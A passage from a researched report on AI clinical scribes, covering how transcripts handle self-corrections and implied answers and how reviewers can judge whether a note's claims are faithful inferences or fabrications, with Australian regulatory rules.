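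Partial cleaning is riskier. If software removes only the "no" from "two, no, three weeks", it leaves "two three weeks", which looks like "two to three weeks". If it removes the apology and the "not" from the thumb spica exchange, the clinician seems to have ordered both a spica and a brace. Even after perfect cleaning, a reviewer can't see that the speaker changed anything, and so can't check whether the software chose the right version.

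Most of the recent research on self-corrections concerns translation and voice assistants, not clinical notes. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026) tested translation systems on 80 extracts from American telephone calls. Putting fillers back into cleaned transcripts did not measurably change translation quality, but putting back false starts and self-repairs lowered it by about three to four points. Reviewers marked 1,098 places where a system had dropped a disfluency and 446 where it had added one or rendered it as the wrong type. Readers have no reason to suspect such omissions, because the text still reads fluently.

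Cleaning a transcript can also make human reviewers agree for the wrong reason. Züfle and colleagues asked people to judge the speakers' emotions. Agreement on whether the tone was positive or negative was 67% for cleaned text, compared with about 61% for both the full transcript and the recording. Two reviewers who agree about a cleaned transcript might have disagreed if they had heard the patient.

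Whether a transcript keeps a speaker's restart can be close to chance. Wagner and colleagues had Whisper produce ten candidate transcripts of each recording. For meeting speech with disfluencies, the two most different candidates typically differed by about 15% of their characters, while for clean read speech they hardly differed. About 60% of Whisper's reported word errors on the meetings came from transcription style, not lost content. A buyer can therefore learn little about self-corrections from a vendor's error rate unless the vendor also explains whether the reference transcript included them.

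Some developers add another language model to correct the transcript. According to *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), models working without the audio introduced errors into 4.0% to 18.1% of another system's error-free drafts, depending on the collection of recordings, and 12.8% to 31.9% of their own. One changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". With the audio, the ranges were 2.6% to 6.9% and 1.0% to 2.6%, respectively. A self-correction looks very much like the confused wording such a model would clean up.

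*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice assistants on spoken tasks, including some in which the user changed a detail mid-sentence. The best system completed 59% of the tasks that included self-corrections. A pipeline that passed Whisper's transcript to the language model GPT-4o completed 18% of them, compared with 45% of all tasks. This suggests that working from a transcript makes self-corrections harder to follow, but the pipeline also often talked over the user, which may explain some of the failures.

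Other results favour the transcript. *VocalBench-DF* (2025) found that Whisper with GPT-4o stayed accurate when speakers modified what they were saying, while models that processed the audio directly got worse. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), Gosai, Vuong and colleagues found that models passed an average of only 18% of tasks involving spoken corrections. When the researchers transcribed the recordings with Whisper and had a synthetic voice read the transcripts aloud, the pass rate on these tasks for models that replied in text rose from 30% to 34%.

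Newer models have overtaken most of those tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current scribes perform. The tests also score only whether the final action is right. An assistant booking a flight to Boston doesn't need to know that the user first said New York, but a doctor may need to know that a patient first denied having chest pain. A transcript that drops the earlier statement can therefore be good enough for the assistant but omit something the clinical note needs.

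Whoever checks the note therefore needs the audio or a verbatim transcript, even if the scribe drafts from a cleaned one. Some speech recognisers can produce either kind. *Reverb* (2024), a paper by the transcription company Rev, describes a setting that runs from fully cleaned to fully verbatim, and reports that caption readers prefer the midpoint. A buyer can test any scribe by acting out a scripted consultation with half a dozen self-corrections, including one that changes only part of a claim and one that breaks off, and comparing the transcript and note with the script.

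## Reading answers: what was conveyed without being said

Even a firm, fluent answer can leave its main point unsaid. A doctor asks a man recovering from a knee operation whether he got to physiotherapy on Monday, and he says, "My car broke down." The doctor will understand that he missed the session, though he hasn't said so. "Missed physiotherapy Monday (car broke down)" is a faithful summary.

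In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice explained how listeners manage this. He observed that people in a conversation normally cooperate, so each expects the other's remarks to suit the purpose of the exchange. They expect enough information but not too much, nothing the speaker believes false or lacks evidence for, and remarks that are relevant and clear. When a remark seems to fall short, the listener looks for something the speaker could have meant that would make it fit. Grice called this implied meaning an implicature.

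For the man with the car, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The doctor asked about physiotherapy, and he answered about his car.
2. Nothing suggests that he is dodging the question, so his answer is probably relevant to it.
3. It is relevant if he needed the car to get there and therefore didn't go.
4. He can expect the doctor to work this out, and he has done nothing to prevent it.

Listeners rarely go through these steps consciously, but Grice insisted that somebody must be able to spell them out, or it isn't an implicature of this kind. The same requirement is useful for a reviewer who wants to accept a claim that nobody stated.

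### Implicature, entailment and guesswork

The man could have said, "My car broke down, but I got the bus," without contradicting himself. Grice called this cancelling the implicature. If the man had said "I missed physio on Monday", he couldn't have added "but I went to it" without withdrawing what he'd said, because those words entail that he missed the session. So a checker can ask whether the speaker could have added "but I don't mean that" and still made sense. If so, the claim doesn't follow from the words alone, and the checker should read on to see whether the speaker did add something like that.

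The test has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example of someone who is asked "Is Tom 65 or blind?" and answers "Tom is 65." The answer conveys a yes, but the speaker can't then deny that Tom is 65 or blind. This isn't a problem for anyone checking a note, because a claim that the words entail has better support than one they only suggest.

A more serious limitation is that guesses also pass the test. Suppose the patient's knee is stiff and the scribe writes "Knee stiff because of missed physiotherapy". The patient could deny that without contradicting himself, but he never conveyed it. For Grice, a listener working out an implicature can draw on background knowledge only if both people have it and each assumes the other does. The doctor knows that a knee can stiffen without exercise after surgery. The patient may not, and if he doesn't, he can't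 have been relying on the doctor to make the connection. The scribe's explanation is a guess from medical knowledge, and it belongs in the note only if the doctor makes it.

Sometimes an answer fits several readings. A doctor asks a woman if she is still smoking, and she says, "There's a baby in the house now." She may have given up, or she may be smoking in the garden. Grice accepted that what a speaker conveys can be indeterminate in this way. Unless the doctor asks again, the note should read "Asked about smoking, mentions baby in the house; current smoking not established."

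A partial answer often conveys that the speaker doesn't know the rest. In one of Grice's examples, a man asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France", which conveys that the other person doesn't know the town. If a clinician asks a daughter what medicines her mother takes and she says "Something for her heart", the note can record a heart medicine whose name the daughter doesn't know, but a scribe that fills in a likely drug has made it up.

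Notes need to include some of what speakers imply, because "Car broke down" by itself would be useless to the next physiotherapist. When a mistake would matter, it is safer to keep the speaker's words beside the interpretation. If a patient answers a question about penicillin allergy with "I had it last winter and I was fine", then "Took penicillin last winter without a reaction" is safer than "No penicillin allergy" and gives the next doctor more information.

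### Reading the answer with its question

Conversation analysts treat a question and its answer as a single unit of two turns. Roca-Cuberes (2014) explains in *Conversation analysis and the study of social institutions* that the first turn makes the second one due. People therefore notice when the second doesn't come. The question also affects what the answer conveys. Barb's "I have to work", another of the encyclopedia's examples, means she isn't coming if Alan has asked about a party, but it means she is going to work if he has asked what she is doing today. A checker who reads only the patient's side of a transcript will misread many short answers.

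A doctor asks, "Any nausea or vomiting?" and the patient answers, "Yeah, some nausea." She has reported nausea and suggested that she didn't vomit, because vomiting would have been more important to mention and she would know if it had happened. This is an implicature, since she could have added "and I was sick twice" without contradicting herself. "Some nausea; did not mention vomiting" is a faithful summary, but "Denies vomiting" attributes to her an answer she didn't give. The doctor could quickly check by asking, "But you weren't actually sick?"

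The same pattern is weaker evidence when the patient might not know the answer. If a doctor asks about heart disease or stroke in the family and a man says, "My dad had a heart attack," he may not know whether his grandmother had a stroke, so his answer doesn't support "No family history of stroke".

Suppose a doctor asks, "Any fevers, chills, night sweats or weight loss?" and the patient says, "No." Logically, that denies every item on the list, so a note that lists all four as denied is faithful to the exchange. The answer is still weak evidence that the patient has none of these symptoms, because they may have been thinking about the last item or have lost track after the second. If the doctor paused after each item, the "no" may answer only the last one, and the checker needs the audio to know whether there were pauses. A doctor who is worried about cancer should ask about weight loss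 separately.

Negative questions cause a different problem. If a doctor asks "No chest pain?" and the patient says "Yeah", he may mean that he has none or that he does have some. A "no" would usually mean that he has no pain. The doctor's next question often shows which was meant. "Good, and your breathing?" suggests that the patient has no pain, while "Where is it?" suggests that he does.

**A "yeah" may show only that the patient is listening.** A doctor says, "Try to cut down on salt, and we'll check your pressure in a month," and the patient says "Yeah" halfway through. A faithful summary can say "Advised to reduce salt" but not "Agrees to reduce salt," because nobody asked him whether he would. Likewise, if a patient says, "I think it's the tablets doing it," and the doctor replies, "Mm-hm, and how are you sleeping?", the doctor hasn't endorsed the theory.

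When a doctor asks about chest pain and the recording is silent until the next question, the patient's answer is missing. She may have nodded, shaken her head or not heard. She probably nodded if the doctor continues with "How often?" and probably shook her head if the doctor moves on to another symptom, but a checker working from audio can't be sure in either case. If the summary reads "Asked about chest pain; no audible answer", the clinician knows to fill in what they saw.

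A patient may also avoid answering. Grice's account assumes that speakers cooperate, but he pointed out that they can opt out. If a doctor asks a man whether he has thought about harming himself, and after a long pause he says, "I've just been tired," it would be wrong to assume he would have mentioned such thoughts if he had them. The note should record the question and his exact reply.

### How the question shapes a "no"

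A doctor's choice of words can make a patient more likely to answer "no." Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, with 20 family doctors in Los Angeles County and a midsized town in Pennsylvania, and 224 patients who had come about an acute problem. Each patient listed their concerns in a survey before the visit. Each doctor saw four patients as usual, and was then randomly assigned one of two questions to ask later patients once they had explained their main problem. Half the doctors asked, "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" The other half asked the same question with "something else" in place of "anything else."

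The "something" question eliminated 78% of unmet concerns, meaning those that patients had listed before the visit but that weren't addressed during it. The researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of the "anything" question from that of asking neither question. Neither question made visits longer. According to *Changing one word in a question from the doctor can dramatically reduce...*, a US government summary of the trial, among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% of those asked the "something" question answered "yes", compared with 53% of those asked the "anything" question.

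"Any" mostly occurs in negative sentences. People say "I don't have any pain" but not "I have any pain", so a question with "any" suggests that the doctor expects a "no".

The 53% figure means that nearly half of the patients who had written down a second concern didn't say so when asked if there was anything else. A note that recorded "No other concerns" for one of these patients would be faithful to what the patient said but wrong about what was on their mind.

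A British study didn't find the same effect. *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, by Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, compared "any other concerns", "some other concerns" and usual practice among 21 general practitioners and 320 patients in southern England. The wording seemed to make no difference to how many concerns patients raised. However, only nine of the 252 patients with complete answers left without raising something they had planned to raise, so neither question could have helped much. In the recordings of usual practice, about half the patients brought up further concerns without being asked. The doctors had volunteered for a study of communication, and because the study was designed to test whether a full trial was feasible, it reported only descriptive statistics.

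The American result is therefore good evidence that one word can matter, but not that it always does. In both studies, doctors asked about further problems, and a patient may respond differently to a specific question such as "Any chest pain?" It would be a mistake to distrust every "no" that follows an "any". It is reasonable to give more weight to a "no" when the doctor asked about one symptom in plain words, and less when the doctor asked "Anything else?" while about to leave.

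### "Mm-hm" and "uh-uh"

Some answers are sounds rather than words. Tran, Latif and colleagues (2023), in *Mm-hm, Uh-uh*, counted such sounds in transcripts of 36 American primary care visits. They found 3,284 among about 136,000 words, and most were fillers or signs of attention. Only 76 carried clinical information, and patients made 75 of those. One patient answered "Uh-uh" when asked about surgery other than a hysterectomy. Others said "Mm-hm" to a statement, such as a doctor's remark that the records showed a complete hysterectomy. More than half of the 76 followed statements rather than questions, so a checker who looks only for question marks would miss them.

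Two people then read the transcripts aloud in a studio, and the researchers ran the recordings through Google's and Amazon's medical speech recognisers in November 2021. As mentioned earlier, both systems got nearly all of the clinically relevant sounds wrong in these tests. Their error rates for ordinary words were 11.8% and 12.8%. Amazon's system mostly left the sounds out, while Google's mostly replaced them. In one exchange, a patient's "Mm-hm", confirming that her vision was good, was transcribed as "Is it".

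The headline figures may exaggerate the harm. By far the most common replacement in Google's transcripts was "Um-hum" for "Mm-hm", which many readers would still take as a yes. But Tran and colleagues counted every error Google made on clinically relevant sounds as a loss of meaning. They found no case of a yes turning into a no. The greater danger was that a question would be left without an intelligible answer, and that a language model drafting the note might then supply one.

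Both products have had five years to improve, so the percentages are out of date. In Kim's 2026 test, a current recogniser missed most "uh"s and "um"s, which suggests that small sounds are still a weak point, although missing a filler matters less than missing an answer. Tran and colleagues were confident that a human listener could interpret most of the sounds from the recording. They also suggested that doctors confirm the sounds aloud (e.g. "Is that a no?"), which works with any software.

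### When a note can say "denies"

In clinical notes, "denies fever" means the patient said they had no fever. It doesn't suggest that the doctor disbelieved them. Such entries are often pertinent negatives. For example, if a man with back pain has no trouble passing urine, dangerous pressure on the nerves at the base of his spine is less likely.

Clinicians interviewed by Cresswell and colleagues reported that their scribe software struggled to capture the reasoning behind their questions, and several began explaining it aloud. Some thought this was good practice anyway, but others found it disrupted how they normally talked to patients. If a doctor says "I'm asking about your bladder because a trapped nerve can affect it", the explanation shows why the answer belongs in the summary and may also prompt the patient to think before replying.

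Scribes can also record a broader denial than the patient gave. For *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (2026), Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues held a focus group with eight psychiatrists in Dubai who had just used a scribe with people trained to play patients. One psychiatrist had asked, "could you hear any voices", and the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist called this "a very good interpretation of the psychiatric terms". Bokhari and colleagues were more wary, because the entry may imply that the clinician asked about the symptom explicitly when they had worded the question differently or never asked it.

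If a patient who was asked about hearing voices said no, "Denies hearing voices" is faithful. "Denies auditory hallucinations" is too broad, because auditory hallucinations also include music, knocking and footsteps. Someone who hears footsteps every night could truthfully say no to voices, and a later psychiatrist who read the broader entry might not ask again. Translating into clinical language is harmless when the clinical term means the same as the words in the question, as when "Are you short of breath?" "No" becomes "Denies dyspnoea".

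A note can say "denies" when somebody raised that particular symptom, the patient gave an intelligible "no", and the patient said nothing later that undoes it. Other situations need other wording:

| What happened | What the note can say |
|---|---|
| "Any fever?" "No." | "Denies fever" |
| "Any fever?" "Not that I've noticed." | "Has not noticed a fever" |
| The patient volunteers, "I haven't felt hot or anything" | "Has not felt hot" |
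| "Any fever?" No audible reply | "Asked about fever; no audible answer" |
| Nobody mentions fever | Nothing, or "Fever not asked about" |
| The doctor reads out a temperature of 36.8 | "Temperature 36.8°C", under Objective |

Scribes can do the most harm in the row where nobody mentions fever, because a list of denials looks complete and doctors are used to seeing one. Bokhari and colleagues describe a better approach, in which the scribe's template marked topics the psychiatrist hadn't covered as "not done". One participant learned from the draft that they hadn't asked about forensic history, meaning past trouble with the law.

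Doctors may need that kind of prompt more than they used to. One of the family doctors interviewed by Huang and colleagues used to look at a half-typed note, wonder why it was so short and realise that a whole group of questions was missing. With a scribe, the doctor had no half-typed note and was more likely to miss such gaps until the patient had left. If the software then fills those gaps with denials, the doctor loses the second chance to spot them.

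### Checking a reading against later turns

The best check on an unstated meaning is to say it aloud and see how the patient responds. Asking "So you missed Monday's session?" lets the man confirm or correct the meaning taken from his remark about his car. Conversation analysts call this a formulation. Harold Garfinkel and Harvey Sacks introduced the idea in 1970. Heritage and Watson (1979), in *Formulations as conversational objects*, narrowed it to one speaker's restatement of another's account, the sense most analysts now use. *Formulation and Clients' Agency in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* explains the two kinds that Heritage and Watson distinguished. The first gives the gist of what the other person has said, as in "So you've felt sick since Sunday but haven't brought anything up." The second draws out an implication, as in "So you'd rather not go up to the higher dose."

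In *Safety-netting strategies for primary and emergency care*, a Swedish study, patients said that hearing the doctor's summary helped them know that the doctor had understood everything as they intended, and let them add what was missing. Some doctors in Huang and colleagues' study had started to summarise aloud at the end of the visit to help the scribe, and believed that it helped patients too. One answered "it hurts here" with "Oh, right there on your medial left knee." This gave the software a location and the patient a chance to object, although a patient who doesn't know that "medial" means the inner side might miss a mistake.

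According to *Treatment decision making in psychiatry*, people who summarize what someone else said select, delete and transform it, often for a purpose. Roca-Cuberes found that psychiatrists used formulations to turn what patients told them into a psychiatric problem. For example, a patient might say she can't face the office, and answer "Yeah" when the doctor says, "So you're anxious about work." The word "anxious" is still the doctor's. The summary "Can't face the office; agrees she is anxious about work" separates what she said herself from what she agreed to.

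The way a patient accepts a summary matters as well. *Reformulating and Mirroring in Psychotherapy* describes a patient talking about how her mother dealt with spiders. When the therapist offered "tough lady", the patient said "yeah", paused for two seconds and added "a bit of a tough one". She had accepted a weaker description than the therapist proposed, and a faithful summary would use her wording.

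A single "yeah" after a summary of six claims doesn't confirm all six, particularly if the patient is already getting ready to leave. A "yeah" to one claim about the patient's own experience is much better evidence, and a correction is better still, because it shows that the patient was listening and willing to disagree. Suppose the doctor says, "So you missed physio on Monday," and the patient replies, "No, my brother drove me in the end." The earlier inference was reasonable, but the patient has corrected it, so the note should read "Attended physiotherapy Monday".

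## Deciding whether a claim is inference or fabrication

A patient who says "My car broke down" expects the doctor to conclude that he missed physiotherapy. Notes also contain conclusions that the software has drawn from medical knowledge and that neither speaker conveyed. In an invented example, a woman tells her doctor, "I'm thirsty all the time, and I'm up four times a night to pee." She adds that she still takes Tritace, a brand of ramipril. The doctor says, "Let's check your blood sugar," and the scribe's draft lists "Diabetes" under Assessment.

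Neither the doctor nor the woman said "diabetes". The entry has some basis, because diabetes commonly causes these symptoms and the doctor is clearly testing for it, but the woman may turn out not to have it. Whether a reviewer calls the entry an inference or a fabrication depends on their standard. A strict reviewer accepts only what the conversation states or entails, while an inference-aware reviewer also accepts what a trained clinician would reasonably conclude. Other reviewers use additional labels for claims that are hard to call either supported or unsupported.

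The problem grew as summarising software improved. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024), two proofreaders marked unsupported passages in summaries of everyday conversations. They found some in about 23% of the summaries by GPT-4, then a leading model. Roughly 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and a smaller language model were "circumstantial inferences", plausible claims that the conversation hinted at but didn't directly support. The figure was 1% for BART, an older kind of model, whose errors were more often failures of logic, such as a misplaced "not".

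In one conversation, Greg and Betsy argue over who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son". Ferracane and colleagues explain such cases with Grice's observation that speakers leave out what they both know. Two parents wouldn't tell each other that Johnny is their son. The researchers thought such inferences could be reasonable in casual talk, but warned that inferring diabetes from a patient's discussion of blood sugar would matter more. The models they tested are now obsolete and the conversations weren't medical, so the percentages are weak evidence about current scribes.

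### The strict standard

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) gives a strict definition of hallucination, the usual research term for unsupported content. The definition includes any diagnosis, drug or piece of history absent from the input, and any unsupported inference about timing or cause, so it counts "Diabetes" as an error.

The best argument for strictness is that a claim can be medically plausible and still be wrong about the patient. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) describes a patient who came with a cough and worries about exams. After asking about other symptoms, the doctor diagnosed diabetes insipidus, a disorder in which the body loses too much water as urine. The generated summary added that the cough was probably a "secondary symptom" of this condition, although the doctor never linked the two. A clinician who read this might stop investigating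 the cough and miss a separate lung disease.

Doctors have seen similar errors in practice. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a 16-week trial in Australian hospital clinics. Of the 43 clinicians who answered a survey, 47% reported hallucinations. The scribe sometimes leaned towards particular diagnoses and their typical features, and one doctor wrote that it "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". The survey doesn't show how many notes were affected. A senior clinician on the project compared 18 of the scribe's notes with the transcripts and gave them an average of 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination.

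These errors can be serious. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a Japanese hospital study, found 19 hallucinations in AI-drafted summaries. Six were fabrications, including nonexistent illnesses and diagnostic labels derived from symptoms, and the researchers rated five of the six as major. The sample is very small, and the software worked from hospital records rather than recorded conversations.

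However, a strict reviewer also rejects useful claims, including ones a speaker only implied, such as "Missed physiotherapy". Heritage and McArthur found that doctors often name no diagnosis. In those cases, a strict scribe would have to leave the Assessment blank for the doctor to fill in. This takes the doctor more time, but it is safer than a guess if the doctor is too busy to check the draft carefully.

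### The inference-aware standard

*Beyond Literal Summarization*, by Vachhani and colleagues at the clinical documentation company Augnito, makes the case for accepting more. It argues that writing a note is an act of interpretation, and that developers who penalise valid inferences will end up with scribes that produce incomplete notes. It sorts claims into five tiers, the second of which has two parts:

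| Tier | What the source contains | What the note says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| 2a. Paraphrase | Pain after every meal | Postprandial pain | Supported |
| 2b. Brand and generic names | Glucophage | Metformin | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning upper-stomach pain, antacid use | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
| 4. Speculated overreach | "No family history" | Family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
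| 5. Contradiction | Patient denies alcohol | Alcohol-related | Hallucinated |

Vachhani and colleagues then instructed a language model to judge each claim in a note. This kind of checker is called an LLM judge. It follows five steps:

1. State the claim.
2. Look for a direct mention, synonym, translation or paraphrase among the facts from the conversation, including facts that belong in other parts of the note.
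3. If there is one, mark the claim as supported and stop.
4. If there isn't, ask whether the claim is a reasonable inference, a standard summary or a medical rewording. If it is, mark it as supported and stop.
5. Otherwise, mark it as hallucinated and give the reason.

Reviewers must always flag a claim that includes a specific drug, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the conversation, a diagnosis that nobody stated and the symptoms don't suggest, or a test or procedure that nobody mentioned. They must also flag any claim that contradicts a stated fact.

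The researchers tried this on notes that a language model had written from 100 anonymised consultations. A strict judge, told to flag anything the speakers hadn't directly stated, flagged 35.2% of claims on average. The inference-aware judge flagged 9.1%, and human annotators flagged 10.4%. Vachhani and colleagues conclude that the strict judge's prompt caused most of its flags, and that the notes were much better than those flags suggested.

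They are right that a checker that flags a third of all claims is of little use if clinicians would accept most of the flagged claims. Fox and colleagues also allow some inference. In their audit, they told the models reviewing possible errors to dismiss any that were "justified clinical inference".

But the drop from 35.2% to 9.1% doesn't show how much inference is safe to accept. The strict judge was more literal than necessary. For example, it flagged "dyspnea on exertion" when the patient had described getting breathless on the stairs. A reviewer who required entailment could accept that wording, because it is just a medical term for what the patient said. Some of the drop therefore comes from accepting synonyms, and the paper doesn't report how much. The inference-aware judge could also use a medical knowledge base and facts from every part of the note, so the new prompt wasn't the only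 change.

The close match with the human annotators is also weak evidence, because it is only a match between averages. If a judge flags nine claims out of 100 and a doctor flags ten, the rates are similar even if they never flag the same claim. In Fox and colleagues' audit, two ways of reviewing the same 115 notes each flagged 27.8% of them, but each flagged five notes that the other didn't. To show that the inference-aware judge agrees with clinicians, Vachhani and colleagues would need to compare verdicts claim by claim.

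They also say little about the annotators. They thank one doctor for manually verifying the notes, but don't report how often annotators agreed. Augnito has a commercial interest in a standard that makes AI-written notes look more accurate. The argument may still be right, but a buyer should want to see someone else repeat the result.

The most serious problem is that the boundary between inference and speculation remains undefined. The paper describes tier 4 claims as having "no inferential basis whatsoever". The tier 4 example in its table contradicts what the patient said, so it could just as well be in tier 5. Another tier 4 example is a family history of cancer that nobody had mentioned. Neither example helps with a claim that has some basis but perhaps not enough, such as "Diabetes" for the thirsty woman. The judge would probably accept that claim at step 4, but only because the judge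 itself decides what is reasonable.

A clinical guideline can establish that a doctor should have ordered a test, but not that the doctor ordered it. The paper nevertheless says the strict judge was wrong to flag plan entries that follow from guidelines. One of its examples is an order for HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over the past few months, for a patient with classic diabetes symptoms. If the doctor forgot to order the test, "HbA1c ordered" would hide the mistake, and a colleague might wait for a result that never comes. Accepting the entry also breaks the paper's own rule that a judge must flag any test nobody mentioned.

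Only the person who saw the patient can supply the finding "in no acute distress." The judge may also mistakenly accept it because the patient's pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs are normal, but somebody in severe pain can have normal vital signs.

### Labels for the doubtful cases

A reviewer with only two labels must either accept "Diabetes" or call it a fabrication. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) add two more labels, Out-Dependent and Ambiguous. They developed these for summaries of written documents such as news articles, but the definitions are precise enough to try on a consultation.

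Let *D* be the source document, *E* outside knowledge about the world, and *s* a sentence in the summary. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail", ¬*s* means that *s* is false, and *E* ∪ *D* means the outside knowledge and the document taken together. The main labels are then:

- **Supported:** *D* ⊨ *s*. The document alone entails the sentence.
- **Contradicting:** *D* ⊨ ¬*s*. The document entails that the sentence is false.
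- **Out-Dependent:** *D* ⊭ *s*, but *E* ∪ *D* ⊨ *s*. The document entails the sentence only with the help of outside knowledge.
- **Fabricated:** *D* ⊭ *s*, *D* ⊭ ¬*s* and *E* ∪ *D* ⊭ *s*. The document doesn't settle the matter, and outside knowledge doesn't establish the sentence either.

One article said the golfer Jack Nicklaus had collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times. The summary is Out-Dependent because the reader has to know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. Annotators who used this label had to cite a reliable source for the outside knowledge. A reviewer of clinical notes could similarly cite a drug reference.

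A sentence is Ambiguous if it or the source has more than one plausible reading and the readings lead to different labels, all of which the annotator keeps. In one summary, a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The sentence is Supported if 2007 is the year of the protests, but Fabricated if it is the year of the move. Similarly, a patient who answers "Yeah" to "No chest pain?" may mean that they have chest pain or that they don't, so "Denies chest pain" could be Supported or Contradicting. Labelling it Ambiguous lets the doctor know that the patient's answer needs clarifying.

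Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of language as part of the source, not as outside knowledge. They include pragmatic knowledge, which lets a listener work out what somebody means by a remark in its context. This suits conversation, because a reviewer can treat "Missed physiotherapy" as supported by "My car broke down" without calling it Out-Dependent. The fit is imperfect because the definitions still require entailment, and the man could still have got to physiotherapy by bus.

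Medicine causes a bigger difficulty, because medical knowledge often makes a diagnosis likely without making it certain. Thirst and frequent urination have causes other than diabetes, so even a textbook and the transcript together don't entail that the woman has it. Under these definitions, "Diabetes" is therefore Fabricated, the same label as a detail with no basis at all. The standards would treat four possible entries in her note as follows:

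| Draft entry | Strict | Inference-aware | Ding and colleagues' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Up four times a night to urinate" | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| "Takes ramipril" (she said Tritace) | Supported only if brand names count as synonyms | Supported | Out-Dependent |
| "Diabetes" | Unsupported | Probably supported | Fabricated |
| "Mother has diabetes" (nobody mentioned her mother) | Unsupported | Hallucinated | Fabricated |

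*The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, published by the scribe company Abridge, has a scale that deals better with probable claims by separating reasonable from questionable inferences. An inference is reasonable if other interpretations are highly unlikely and most clinicians would feel confident drawing it from the transcript alone. It is questionable if other interpretations are also plausible and most clinicians wouldn't feel confident. The scale's other levels are "directly supported", "unmentioned" and "contradiction".

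By this test, "Diabetes" for the thirsty woman is questionable, because most doctors would want to see the blood result first. The test is hard to apply without asking several clinicians, and Abridge acknowledges that they may disagree about whether an inference is reasonable. Abridge's example of a likely inference is a note that mentions diabetes after a conversation about continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c. Diabetes is the most likely explanation, but doctors also prescribe metformin to some people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is raised but below the diabetic range.

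Middle labels mark the claims that need a decision from the doctor, so they help only if somebody looks at those claims before signing the note.

### Six questions to ask about a doubtful claim

The following questions combine the most useful parts of the three standards. A reviewer can answer them without formal definitions.

1. **Whose claim is it?** A symptom rests on the patient's word, and a diagnosis on the doctor's. One scribe in Bokhari and colleagues' psychiatric study recorded a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it wasn't. Only the psychiatrist could supply that observation.

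2. **Which words support it?** The reviewer should be able to point to them. If the only support is that patients like this usually have the condition, the claim is a guess about this patient.

3. **What outside knowledge does it need?** Matching Tritace to ramipril takes a drug reference, and turning "yesterday" into a date takes the date of the visit. Both are easy to check. In one case from Fox and colleagues' audit, a scribe turned "last December" into December 2025, which didn't fit the age the patient had given. Identifying the cause of a symptom takes clinical judgement, so the doctor should confirm it.

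4. **Would the speaker accept it?** The reviewer should imagine reading the sentence back to the person it is attributed to. The man whose car broke down would probably accept "Missed physiotherapy". The doctor who ordered a blood sugar test might well object to "Diabetes" but accept "Possible diabetes".

5. **How firmly is it written?** The note shouldn't sound more certain than the speaker. Ding and colleagues' instructions to automatic checkers allow a summary to be less certain than its source but not more. That is too lenient for a clinical note. If a patient says that penicillin once put her in intensive care with a severe allergic reaction, "Possible penicillin allergy" could lead a doctor to take the risk too lightly.

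6. **What follows if it is wrong?** Abridge grades the severity of an unsupported claim separately from how well the transcript supports it, and treats subtle errors in a dose as among the most serious because they are hard to notice. In Fox and colleagues' audit, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Another doctor might then withhold aspirin from somebody who was having a heart attack.

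The last question should determine how much evidence a reviewer asks for and how quickly they take the matter to the doctor, but it shouldn't make a guess acceptable just because little depends on it. A reviewer doesn't need to replay the recording to check whether a patient went on holiday to Spain or Portugal, unless the doctor suspects an infection caught abroad.

For the thirsty woman, writing "Diabetes" under Assessment presents it as the doctor's diagnosis. Her symptoms and the doctor's decision to check her blood sugar support a suspicion, but the doctor hasn't made the diagnosis. A wrong label could stay in her record for years, while a more cautious entry has almost no downside because the test is already planned. The scribe could propose "Possible diabetes; check blood sugar" and ask the doctor to confirm "possible diabetes." If the doctor doesn't confirm it, the scribe can still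 write "Thirst, up four times a night to urinate; check blood sugar."

The same inference would be false under Subjective. Suppose the draft says "Patient concerned about diabetes". Many people with her symptoms would be worried, but she has said nothing to suggest that she is. A doctor who reads the note later might assume that somebody had already talked to her about diabetes.

The doctor can adopt "Possible diabetes" as an assessment, because an assessment is the doctor's own opinion, but signing the note can't make it true that the patient expressed a concern. A scribe can therefore suggest an inference under Assessment if the suggestion is clearly marked and the doctor actually considers it. Under Subjective, the scribe should include only what the patient said or conveyed.

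Even a marked suggestion carries some risk. Psychiatrists in Bokhari and colleagues' study worried about anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first answer one sees. A doctor who reads "Possible diabetes" in a draft may think less about other causes than one who has to write the Assessment from scratch. A hospital might therefore reasonably leave unstated diagnoses out of drafts.

### The Australian rule

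Australia's medicines and medical devices regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), uses a test close to the strict standard. A scribe that only records, transcribes and summarises is not a medical device if it adds no clinical content "not explicitly stated by the health professional". A scribe that suggests diagnoses, treatments or investigations, or generates clinical conclusions, probably is a medical device. If it is, its supplier must enter it in the national register before selling it, unless an exemption applies.

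Under the guidance, for example, a scribe that suggests billing or diagnostic codes for a visit stays outside the rules for medical devices if it matches codes only to clinical terms that somebody said aloud and doesn't deduce a diagnosis from implicit information. A disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" doesn't keep a product outside those rules if it has features that suggest diagnoses.

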